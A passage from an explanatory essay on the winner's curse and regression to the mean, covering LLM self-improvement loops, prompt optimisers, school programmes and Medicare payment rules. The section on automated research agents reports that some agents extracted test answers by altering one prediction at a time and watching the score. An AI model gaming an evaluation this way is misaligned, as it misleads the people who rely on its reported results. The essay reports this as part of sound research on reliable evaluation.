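If several candidates are equally good and their scores contain independent, normally distributed noise, the best score is too high by an average of κ standard deviations, where κ is the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. κ is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for sixteen and about 2.6 for 150.

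Real candidates differ, so the winner deserves part of its lead. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this for AI systems that improve themselves. Let σ be the standard deviation of the candidates' measured gains in one round, and ρ the share of their variance that comes from real differences. The winner leads the average candidate by σκ, and only a share ρ of that lead is real, which leaves:

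average overstatement of the winner's gain = (1 − ρ) × σ × κ

This is the rule (1 − ρ)d from the school example, where d is now the winner's lead over the average candidate. The incumbent's luck shifts every candidate's measured gain by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which candidate wins. This luck averages zero on fresh items.

Suppose a model writes four new versions of its instructions. Their real effects have a standard deviation of 6 points, and testing each version on 16 items adds noise with a standard deviation of 8. Measured gains have a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.36. The winner leads the average version by 10.3 points, of which 3.7 are real and 6.6 are luck. With sixteen versions, 6.4 points of the lead are real and 11.3 are luck, so testing more versions finds better instructions but overstates their gains more. With four versions and 256 items, the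 standard deviation of the noise falls to 2 points, and the winner's lead includes 5.9 real points and 0.7 points of luck.

### Harmful changes that look like gains

Because a loop keeps the best-scoring change only if it beats the incumbent, the overstatement is larger when most changes are harmful. Hu and Tang give the case of a single change that makes the system worse by one standard deviation of the noise. If that standard deviation is 8 points, the change lowers the true score by 8 points but still outscores the incumbent about 16% of the time. When it does, it appears to gain about 4 points on average, which overstates its true effect by about 12 points, or 1.53 standard deviations.

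If the model proposes four such changes each round and their errors are independent, at least one will outscore the incumbent in about half the rounds. If each round used fresh selection items, the system would lose about 4 points a round on average, even though every change it accepted looked like an improvement.

Garrabrant called regressional Goodhart mild because the option with the highest score is still the best bet. That holds among candidates of the same kind, such as four rewrites of one instruction. But if the typical rewrite does harm, the current instruction can be a better bet than a rewrite that scores higher.

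### What the loops really gained

Hu and Tang ran loops in which small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions. The tasks were to sort questions into 50 types (TREC), sort bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solve grade-school maths problems (GSM8K). Each loop began with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each round, the model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions. In some runs, they also scored every version on 600 held-out items, which were not used in the selection.

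On TREC, 75% to 100% of the first round's rewrites beat the original sentence. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current sentence, depending on the model and task. The average rewrite lowered held-out accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. With 16 selection items, the winner's real lead over the other rewrites was 1% to 51% of its measured lead. For selection sets of 8 to 256 items, the formula predicted this share with an average error of about 6 percentage points.

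They then ran a larger study, with hypotheses they had written down in advance. Each loop reused one selection set for 20 rounds and accepted any winner that scored above the incumbent. This table gives averages over eight runs, in percentage points:

| Task and model size | Real gain, 16 items | Final score too high by | Real gain, 256 items | Final score too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion parameters | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
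| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

On Banking77 with 16 items, the score on the selection set rose by 12.5 points even though the instructions had not improved. Larger selection sets made the scores more accurate on every task but led to clearly better instructions only on TREC. They cost sixteen times as much to run.

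A bad starting instruction can hide the problem, because almost any rewrite will really improve on it. Hu and Tang therefore gave a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, a competent instruction from one of its own earlier runs. With 16 selection items, the loops' measured gains were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77. With 256 items, the measured gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and held-out accuracy rose by 4.3 and 1.8.

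These figures come from four runs of each kind. Hu and Tang added four more after seeing the results, which makes the combined significance tests exploratory, but the pattern was the same.

They also tested GEPA, a prompt optimiser that has a model reflect on its mistakes, rewrites the instruction and returns the version that scores best on a validation set. With 16 validation items, measured accuracy on TREC rose by 38.8 points, while held-out accuracy rose by 19.2. The final score was about 14 points too high and the starting score about 5.5 points too low, so luck in both scores inflated the gain. On Banking77, the measured gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. GEPA's developers published results on separate test sets, so this does not mean that their published gains are wrong.

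Longer searches produced more illusory improvement. In new runs with more than twice the budget, the measured gain on TREC was 45.0 points, while the real gain was 18.5.

But a small validation set did not make GEPA's instructions worse. At the larger budget, the runs with 16 items found about 91 candidate programs and those with 256 items found only 9, because each test with 16 items used much less of the budget. The real gains on TREC were about the same. MIPROv2, another optimiser, chose from nearly the same instructions whatever the size of its validation set, and the larger set raised its real gain on TREC from 5.8 to 11.4 points. A few items may therefore be enough to find a good instruction if they allow a much wider search, but they are too few to measure how good it is.

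### Lock-in

When a loop reuses its selection set, the winner's luck becomes part of the next baseline. Suppose an incumbent with a true level of 60 scored 68 on the selection set. A rewrite with a true level of 64 will tend to score about 64, unless the same items happen to favor it too. The rewrite then looks 4 points worse than the incumbent although it is 4 points better, and the loop rejects it, a problem Hu and Tang call lock-in.

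In the preregistered study, the incumbent's score with 16 items was too high by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 in the last ten, after adjusting for luck in the starting instruction's score. For changes that replaced an earlier winner, the measured gains were 5.2 points too high, compared with the 9.7 that the model predicts for fresh items. This is consistent with an incumbent being harder to beat when its score is lucky, but doesn't prove it.

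It is less clear that lock-in hides important improvements. In the runs where Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on held-out items, the share of rewrites that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. On the held-out items, it fell only from 50% to 16%. At face value, about one late rewrite in seven was an improvement that the loop rejected, but nearly all of these were better by less than 1.8 points, which is about the standard error of the held-out measurement. The share of rewrites that were better by more than 1.8 points on the held-out items fell from 32% to 2.3%, a drop similar to the one on the selection set.

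Using new selection items in every round would prevent lock-in. Hu and Tang tried this on TREC in three early runs, which accepted 33 changes in total instead of 16. More of the accepted changes were harmful (39% compared with 25%), and the final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Three runs are too few to be conclusive, but an acceptance threshold that is too high could protect a system when most proposed changes make it worse.

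### Stricter rules for accepting a change

One remedy is to require stronger evidence before replacing the current version. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares a loop that keeps every change that scores higher to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and believes whichever ones look significant.

PACE treats each decision as a betting game. The candidate and the incumbent answer the same questions, and the test ignores questions that both get right or both get wrong. The test starts with a stake of 1 and bets half its stake on the candidate for each remaining question. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The loop accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight straight wins, or ten wins if there is one loss.

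If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, so the stake cannot grow on average. A theorem about such games shows that the chance the stake ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 5%, however long the game goes on. The loop can therefore check the stake after every question and stop early without raising the error rate.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen models, using 40 questions to select changes and a separate 120 to audit them. In one experiment, the starting instruction contained a deliberately harmful sentence, so removing it would be a large real gain. The simple rule of keeping any change that scored higher accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them did not improve results in the audit. PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful sentence. In another experiment, there was no large gain to find, and the models' answers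 varied at random. The simple rule still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% did not help, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted less than one change per run.

An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did about as well in both experiments, so the betting was not essential there. PACE can also miss smaller gains. When the harmful sentence was milder, the simple rule gained 18 points and PACE 14.

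The 5% limit applies to each candidate, not to a whole run, so a hundred useless candidates could produce five false acceptances on average. Hu and Tang also point out that the limit no longer holds if a loop picks the best of several candidates before testing it, or reuses the same items from round to round. Picking the best of four independent, useless candidates, for example, could raise the chance of a false acceptance to as much as 19%.

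A rule can also take into account how good the model's proposals usually are. If changes alter the true level by μ on average with a standard deviation of s, and the measurement noise is independent with a standard deviation of e, Hu and Tang show that the best rule for a single decision is:

accept if measured gain > −μ × e² / s²

If the average change lowers the score by 5 points, s is 6 and e is 8, the measured gain must exceed 8.9 points to justify keeping the change. The simple rule of keeping any change with a measured gain above zero is best only when the average change neither helps nor harms.

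In the preregistered study, Hu and Tang tested a calibrated version of this rule, with μ and s estimated from earlier runs, along with a standard significance test and a select-then-confirm rule, which picks the winner on half of the items and checks it on the other half. None of them beat simple acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the calibrated rule ended 2.1 points lower than simple acceptance on average and select-then-confirm 1.6 points lower, though neither difference was statistically significant. On TREC, the significance test ended 7.4 points lower with the smaller model and 12.3 points lower with the larger one. On Banking77 it accepted no changes, which avoided the small average loss from simple acceptance.

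The calibrated rule had done better when Hu and Tang tested decisions one at a time on fresh items. It beat simple acceptance by 0.77 points per decision, mainly because it accepted a change in 8% of cases instead of 44%. In a whole run on reused items, lock-in may already limit how many changes the simple rule accepts, so a stricter rule helps less.

Hu and Tang did not run PACE itself over whole loops, but they used a similar betting test in early runs. With 16 items, that test accepted no changes, so it missed a gain of 15.8 points on TREC and avoided a loss of 5.4 points on Banking77. These results are broadly consistent with ZayxShawn's. A strict test lost little in ZayxShawn's loops because they had either one large improvement to find or none, whereas TREC had several moderate improvements that were too small to confirm with 16 items.

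### A separate audit

Hu and Tang get better results when they measure the loop's progress separately. They score the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items held out from every decision. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 selection items needs to score its candidates.

In 151 runs with 16 selection items, the loop's own estimate of its gain was 10.8 points too high on average, and its typical error (the root mean square) was 15.5 points. The audit removed the average bias and reduced the typical error to 5.7 points. The audited estimates were also more accurate than the own estimates of loops with 64 selection items, which took four times the resources to run.

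But the real gain in these runs averaged only 6.2 points, so a 64-item audit often cannot show whether a particular run improved anything. Doubling the audit to 128 items reduces the error only to 4.4 points. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

A loop can also use the differences between candidates to work out how much of each winner's lead was luck, and correct its estimate without extra evaluation. This reduced the average bias to 0.7 points, but the typical error was still 10.7. When the selection set is reused, all the candidates can share some of the incumbent's luck, which comparing them with each other cannot detect.

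An audit gives an unbiased score only if nobody uses it to choose among results. If a developer audits ten finished loops and publishes the best result, the audit has become another selection set, and the published score is biased.

### Reporting the best of many prompts

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a correction for searches that end with a shortlist of prompts. Their method, SIREN, makes ten random splits of a separate pool of test items into two halves. For each split, it uses the scores on one half to weight the prompts, then takes the weighted average of their scores on the other half.

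They tested it on maths and law questions with eleven models, two search methods and four budgets, which gave 176 cases. Taken at face value, the best prompt's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method. In 109 cases, these scores correctly indicated whether the tuned system beat the default one, while SIREN was right in 167. In one case, the tuned system's reference value was 19.3%, slightly below the default's 19.6%, but its best prompt scored 21.4%.

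These figures probably exaggerate the winner's curse. The reference value is a weighted average over the shortlist, and in the main experiments a prompt that scored 10 points higher than another got only about 10% more weight. The best prompt may really be better than that average, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap partly reflects the choice of rule. Their study also included a method that picks the best prompt on one half of the items and scores it on the other. Face-value scores were only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than the scores from this method for each combination of subject and search method, and this smaller gap is probably closer to the effect of luck alone.

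### Simpler methods, repeated runs and task order

Held-out items can show that a loop produced a real gain, but a simpler method might have produced the same gain. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that revise a model's harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around it. Earlier researchers had often reported a harness's performance on the same tasks they used to search for it.

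Wang and colleagues let the system revise its harness on 45 of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, picked the best version on another 10 and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score of three models was 63.2% both before and after. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to overfitting, but the evidence for this is weak. When they searched and tested on the same tasks, the average rose by only about two points, from 67.6% to 69.7%. Each of the 34 test tasks is worth nearly three points, so the test could easily miss a real two-point gain.

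The comparison with simpler methods is more convincing. Given five attempts and a test that recognises a correct solution, a model solved 82.0% of the tasks with an unchanged harness and 79.0% with a harness that was revised between attempts. Much of the apparent benefit of revising the harness can therefore come from having several attempts.

Revising the harness helped on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to work out as it plays. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3 to 77.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The versions with a fixed harness had the same action budget and could also count their best result, so extra attempts do not explain the difference. But the models revised the harness separately for each game, so these results do not show that a harness revised for one game would help in another.

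Luck can also affect a whole run. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that write notes after each task and consult them in later ones. An early success or mistake can affect the notes and, through them, everything that follows. They ran each version three times. On 180 tasks that involved the GitLab website, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points for an agent without notes and 7.8 points for one that used a note-taking method called ReasoningBank. Notes increased the variation between runs in 17 of the paper's 24 comparisons.

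On the full WebArena benchmark, ReasoningBank raised the average score by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. That gain depended on the usual task order, which runs roughly from easy to hard. When the tasks were shuffled, ReasoningBank lowered the score by 4.5 points. Repeating the runs in the usual order would not have revealed this loss. The agents' notes often recommended unavailable methods, such as calling a website's programming interface when the agent could use only a browser. Clearer instructions and more feedback recovered 31% of the loss.

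### Automated research agents

AI research agents run a similar loop in which the candidates are training methods. Wen and colleagues' agents recovered 0.97 of a performance gap, but they could submit results without limit, so the researchers concede that "essentially our test set is a validation set". Some agents also worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was very strict, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

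Chen and colleagues added more safeguards to their later study, which covered ten faults. The agents never saw the questions in the tests they were trying to improve on, and another test for each fault was hidden from them entirely. For all ten faults, the method that scored best on the tests the agents were trying to improve on also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. If the methods had no effect, each would have had about an even chance of beating the untrained model, and the chance of all ten doing so would be about one in a thousand.

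For each fault, Chen and colleagues then chose whichever of the leading methods scored best on the hidden test. Because that test had now influenced a choice, they used another one for the final check: Petri, a tool that simulates difficult conversations to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods reduced the faults in almost every comparison on Petri, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Training against several tests seems to have mattered, because methods that agents had developed against only one did not generalise.

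The comparison with human researchers is less reliable. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 scores, whereas the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because if all 150 methods were equally good, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 25 points to put the best one 65 points too high. But the agents could learn from feedback many times, so the figures do not show whose first ideas were better.

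In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways of training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best scored 65% on Petri, close to the released model's 72%. This time the best method was chosen by its Petri score, so the 65% is probably somewhat too high.

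## Separating real improvement from noise

In the school example, a programme that raises the true levels of the worst hundred schools by 2 points seems to raise them by 8.3, because regression to the mean adds the other 6.3. An evaluator has to separate the 2 points from the 6.3. A government that wants to pay for improvement has a harder job, because it has to judge each school separately.

### A comparison group chosen by the same rule

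The most reliable method is to pick the worst hundred schools as before and then choose fifty of them at random for the programme. Both groups gain about 6.3 points from regression to the mean, so the difference between their average gains is the 2 points that the programme added. The evaluator doesn't need to know how reliable the test is or how the scores are distributed. The comparison also removes the effect of anything else that affects both groups equally, such as an easier test in the second year.

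The government has to leave fifty struggling schools out of the programme, at least for a while, and fifty may still be too few. The difference between the groups' average gains has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the evaluator could easily miss a real effect of 2 points. Even with the most efficient analysis, the evaluator would need about 230 schools in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

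Some companies have a reason to avoid using a control group. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* (Linden, 2013) reports that companies selling disease management have long argued for evaluations without one, although they recognise that regression will make their results look better. But a control group can confirm that a programme works. Tutoring usually goes to children who have fallen behind, so their scores would tend to rise anyway. J-PAL still found that tutoring consistently improved learning across 96 randomised evaluations.

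Random assignment removes regression to the mean from the difference between the groups but not from each group's own gain. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, describe a trial of an "anti-ageing" skin cream that relied on each group's gain instead of the difference between them. Wrinkles improved significantly in the cream group but not in the placebo group, and the media reported that the cream worked, although the difference between the groups was not significant.

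If two treatments are equally good and each group has a probability P of showing a significant improvement, the chance that exactly one group does is 2P(1 − P). This can be as high as 50%, whereas a valid test would give a false result only 5% of the time. Suppose the school programme had no effect and each group contained eight schools. Regression alone would make each group's gain significant about half the time, so about half of all such trials would seem to show that only one group had improved.

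A control group doesn't explain why its own members improved. J-PAL suggests adding another comparison group that has less contact with the researchers, which could show whether being measured or taking part in a study changes people's behaviour.

When a treatment's effects wear off quickly, each patient can serve as their own control by spending one period on the treatment and another without it. But a patient who joins during a pain flare tends to improve more in whichever period comes first. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* recommends measuring such patients several times before treatment starts.

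If random assignment is impossible, an evaluator can compare schools on either side of a cut-off, as in Chile, or use a pretend start date to estimate how much regression to the mean to expect.

### New baselines and averaged baselines

A government without a control group can test the worst hundred schools again before the programme starts and use the new score as the baseline. The bad luck that helped get them chosen doesn't affect the new test if the noise is independent. Without a programme, the schools average 48.8 on both the new test and the follow-up, so there is no illusory gain. A held-out audit works the same way for an AI system, because its items weren't used to choose the winner.

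The new score must not affect which schools stay in the programme. Suppose the government drops every school that has risen above the original cut-off of about 47.2. On average, the 42 or so that remain have had bad luck on both tests, and their scores will rise by about 4.1 points at follow-up even if the programme does nothing.

Another option is to average several baselines before choosing the schools. As Linden explains, this divides the variance of the noise by the number of measurements. With four tests, the noise variance falls from 36 to 9, the reliability rises from 0.64 to 0.88, and the illusory gain of the worst tenth falls from 6.3 points to 1.8. The government also chooses better, because the true levels of the schools it picks are almost two points lower on average than those of schools picked with a single test. Pooling eleven evaluations of an untrained AI model reduced noise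 for the same reason.

Both methods work less well if bad periods last. Suppose that half of the noise variance comes from troubles, such as a long vacancy for a head teacher, that affect every baseline test but are over by the follow-up. The illusory gain of the worst tenth would then be much larger:

| Baseline | Illusory gain if noise is independent | Illusory gain if half of it persists |
|---|---|---|
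| One score, also used to choose the schools | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| New score after choosing on one | 0 | 3.2 |
| Average of four, also used to choose | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| New score after choosing on the average of four | 0 | 3.4 |

Averaging four scores does little to correct for a temporary problem that lowers all of them. The government could wait until most such problems have passed before it measures the new baseline, but some schools would then go without help when they needed it most. It could instead use scores from many earlier years, but a school's true level may have changed since then.

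### Estimating the true level

If the government cannot test the schools again, it can estimate their true levels from the scores it has. The psychologist Truman Kelley gave a formula for this:

estimated true level = ρ × measured score + (1 − ρ) × group average

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls every score towards the average. A school that scored 50 gets an estimate of 53.6, as calculated earlier. If the government uses that estimate as the baseline, schools that scored 50 will show no gain on average unless their true levels have changed. The estimate for any one school is still rough, since true levels vary around it with a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

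The reliability, ρ, has to be estimated separately. The best estimate is usually the correlation between repeated scores of schools that had no programme, with the tests about as far apart as the baseline and follow-up will be. Test publishers often estimate reliability from how well the questions in a single test agree with one another. This method accounts for luck in the choice of questions but not for disturbances on the day, such as a disruptive pupil or a barking dog, so the estimate tends to be too high. If the government used 0.9 when the right figure was 0.64, it would put the true level of a school that scored 40 at 42 instead of 47.2, and most of the illusory gain would remain.

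Noisier scores need more shrinkage. In the earlier example of small and large schools, the noise had standard deviations of 8 and 4 points, which gives reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. A score of 40 then becomes 50 for a small school and 44 for a large one.

Medicare uses a form of shrinkage in its readmission penalties. HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary from an association of health care finance managers, explains that the numerator of the readmission ratio is a prediction from a hierarchical model, not the raw number of readmissions. Such a model pulls the estimates for hospitals with few patients more strongly towards the average.

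Shrinkage can be unfair to schools that really are weak. A school whose true level is 50 will get an estimate of 53.6 on average. If the government pays for gains above that baseline, the school has to improve by 3.6 points before it has an even chance of any payment. Averaging four tests before applying the formula reduces this handicap to 1.2 points.

An evaluator can also calculate the regression expected for a whole group and subtract it from the group's gain, but the result can be wrong if the calculation's assumptions don't hold. Linden tested this method on the 118 people in the control group of a health coaching study, who answered a health questionnaire twice, three months apart. The 34 with the lowest scores improved by 8.3 points without coaching, while the formula for a normal distribution predicted 3.4. The scores were skewed, and the lowest scorers started further below average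 than they would have in a normal distribution. That explains only part of the error, because applying the simpler rule (1 − ρ)d to their actual starting average still predicts a gain of only 4.2.

### Change scores and baseline adjustment

Even in a randomised trial, one group may start lower by chance. Many researchers try to correct for this by comparing how much each group changed. But Vickers and Altman (2001) point out in *Analysing controlled trials with baseline and follow up measurements* that regression to the mean makes this correction too large.

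Suppose the fifty programme schools start 1 point below the fifty controls. Without the programme, only 0.64 of that point is likely to remain at follow-up. If the programme raises true levels by 2 points, comparing only the follow-up scores gives an effect of about 1.4 points, because the programme schools started lower. Comparing the changes gives about 2.4, because part of the starting gap was due to chance and would likely have closed without the programme.

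Vickers and Altman recommend fitting a regression that estimates how strongly the baseline predicts the follow-up:

follow-up = constant + a × baseline + b × group

Here "group" is 1 for treated cases and 0 for controls, so b is the effect of treatment. In the school example, a would be about 0.64 and b about 2. Comparing follow-up scores alone amounts to setting a to 0, and comparing changes amounts to setting it to 1. The regression, also called analysis of covariance, estimates a from the data.

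In a trial of acupuncture for shoulder pain, 52 people rated their pain and function on a 100-point scale, where higher scores were better. The acupuncture group happened to start with better scores than the sham group, so comparing changes from baseline understated the benefit. A regression of follow-up score on baseline score and treatment gave a coefficient of 0.71 for baseline score and 12.7 for acupuncture. For a patient who started at 50, it predicts a follow-up score of 72.2 with acupuncture and 59.5 with the sham treatment.

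The regression also needs fewer patients. If baseline and follow-up scores have a correlation of 0.6, a trial that needs 85 patients to compare follow-up scores would need 68 to compare changes and 54 to use the regression. When the correlation is above about 0.8, the regression and a comparison of changes differ little. *Does Exercise Improve Cognitive Performance?* reports that methodologists generally favour adjusting for the baseline when groups are randomised.

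### Lord's paradox

Without randomisation, the two methods can give very different answers even in a huge sample. In 1967 the psychometrician Frederic Lord imagined a university that weighed its students in September and again in June to study the effects of its dining hall food. Neither the men's average weight nor the women's had changed. One statistician concluded that there was no sign of an effect on either sex. Another compared men and women who had weighed the same in September, found that the men were heavier in June, and concluded that the men had gained more.

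The imaginary schools can produce the same disagreement. Suppose, as before, that half are in poor districts and average 54, and half are in rich districts and average 66. The government runs a useless programme in all the poor-district schools and only there. Both averages stay the same, so a comparison of changes correctly gives an effect of zero. But when a poor-district school and a rich-district school both score 60, the poor-district school has probably had good luck and the other bad luck. At follow-up, the poor-district school's score tends to fall and the other's tends to rise, so the regression with baseline adjustment makes the useless programme appear to lower scores by about 6.8 points.

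If the government instead chooses the hundred schools with the worst scores, comparing changes again gives 9 points for a programme that really adds 2. Baseline adjustment gives the correct 2, because the regression accounts for the score used to choose the schools.

Both methods can be accurate as descriptions. Comparing changes shows whether the gap between the groups has widened or narrowed, while baseline adjustment shows whether cases from the two groups with the same baseline had different outcomes at follow-up. To treat either result as the effect of a programme, an evaluator has to assume something about what would have happened without it. Comparing changes requires the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount, while baseline adjustment requires the assumption that treated and untreated cases with the same measured baseline would have had the same average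 outcome at follow-up.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl argued that both of Lord's statisticians were right because each had estimated a different effect. Tennant, Tomova and colleagues (2023) cite this argument in *Lord's 'paradox' explained* but find it insufficient. In their view, researchers usually want to know whether something such as sex or diet altered the outcome after the baseline, and both methods give biased answers to that question.

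In a simulation of students' weights, researchers made being male add 6.0 kg during the year for a given starting weight, while the average gap between the sexes stayed the same. Comparing weight changes gave an estimated effect of 0.0 kg. Adjusting for baseline weight gave 7.8 kg when the scales were noisy, 7.0 kg when each baseline was the average of two measurements, and 6.0 kg when there was no noise. The researchers conclude that change scores do badly whenever the supposed cause affects the baseline or is affected by it, which they say is the case in most observational studies.

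Their warning is useful, but it doesn't make baseline adjustment safe. In the poor-district example, the change scores are right, and baseline adjustment is off by 6.8 points, entirely because of noise in the baseline. Averaging four baselines would reduce the error to 2.9. An evaluator who has only the two rounds of scores cannot tell whether the schools are more like that example or like the simulated students, and has to find out how the groups were formed. If the two methods disagree and nobody knows how the groups were formed, the honest course is to report both results.

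### Targets for level, improvement or the better of the two

Evaluators can report an uncertain result, but a payment rule has to set a definite amount for each school or hospital. Paying for high scores favours schools that start high, while paying for improvement rewards noise more and gives nothing to an excellent school that stays excellent.

Medicare's hospital value-based purchasing programme scores hospitals on both achievement and improvement over their own baseline, and uses the better score for each measure. CMS withholds 2% of each participating hospital's basic payments and redistributes the money according to performance. HFMA puts the total at about $1.9 billion, shared among 2,448 hospitals, for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

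eCFR's *Adjustments to the Base Operating DRG Payment Amounts* contains the current rules. For most measures, CMS sets an achievement threshold at the median of all hospitals in the baseline period and a benchmark at the average of the best tenth. A hospital that reaches the benchmark at follow-up gets 10 points. A hospital below the benchmark can get 1 to 9 points for reaching the threshold or 0 to 9 for improving on its own baseline, whichever is higher. For survival after a heart attack, Quality Reporting Center's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program Quick Reference Guide* (2024) gives a threshold of 87.8% and a benchmark of 89.3%. The baseline period began in July 2017, and the follow-up ran from July 2022 to June 2025.

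In a simplified version of this rule for the 1,000 schools, the threshold is the median, 60, and the benchmark is 77.55. Points rise evenly from 0 to 10 between a starting point and the benchmark. The starting point is the threshold for the level score and the school's own baseline for the improvement score. A school that scores 65 at follow-up gets 2.8 points for its level, but if its baseline was 50, it gets 5.4 points for improvement instead. Because a lower starting point gives more points, the rule measures each school from its own baseline or the median, whichever is lower, so bad luck at baseline can raise a school's score but never reduce it.

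This table gives the average number of points when both scores contain noise with a standard deviation of 6:

| True level | Level only | Better of level and improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 50 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Rises from 50 to 55 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Stays at 60 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Stays at 70 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

Under the combined rule, a school that stays at 50 gets about one point from luck. A school that really improves from 50 to 55 earns about 1.1 extra points, compared with only 0.3 under the level target. This seems a reasonable tradeoff if the aim is to help weak schools improve, though noise contributes nearly as much to the improving school's reward as its real improvement does. The level target also rewards luck. A school that stays at the threshold of 60 gets 1.4 points on average, because it earns points when noise lifts its score above 60 and loses none when noise lowers it.

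Halving the noise in both scores, for example by averaging four years of tests, would roughly halve the reward for staying at 50. Requiring a minimum gain, like Medicare's minimum savings rates, would also filter out some luck, and letting the reward go negative would penalize schools whose scores fall. But both of these changes would make the scheme less attractive to the weak schools it is meant to encourage.

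In the hospital programme, CMS converts points into payments so that hospitals as a group get back exactly what it withheld. If some hospitals earn extra points by chance, each point is worth less, so other hospitals lose money and Medicare pays no more in total.

Noise can be large compared with the differences the programme rewards. A hospital needs only 25 heart attack patients in the follow-up period for that measure to count. If each patient has an 88% chance of surviving, the hospital's raw survival rate has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, more than four times the distance between the threshold and the benchmark. With 1,000 patients, the standard deviation would still be 1.0 point. CMS's adjusted rates vary less, especially for small hospitals, because the adjustment shrinks them towards the average.

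From fiscal year 2032, the follow-up period for the five death-rate measures will shrink from three years to two, according to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). A shorter period normally makes results noisier, but CMS will also start counting patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run plans that now cover more than half of Medicare's members. If half of a hospital's heart attack patients are in those plans, two years of data with them included will cover a third more patients than three years without them, so the measure may become more reliable.

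For patient surveys and infection rates, the baseline and the follow-up are each a single year. In HFMA's schedule, 2026 is the follow-up year for payments in fiscal year 2028 and the baseline year for those in 2030. A hospital below the median that does well in 2026 will therefore find it harder to earn improvement points two years later, which is a mild form of the ratchet effect.

CMS had also planned to give bonus points for good performance to hospitals that treat many poor patients. WHA's *Inpatient PPS Rule Brief FFY 2026 Final Rule* reports that CMS removed this "Health Equity Adjustment" from the programme beginning with fiscal year 2026. Hospitals that start low because of the patients they serve now depend more on improvement points, and therefore on chance variation in their own baselines.
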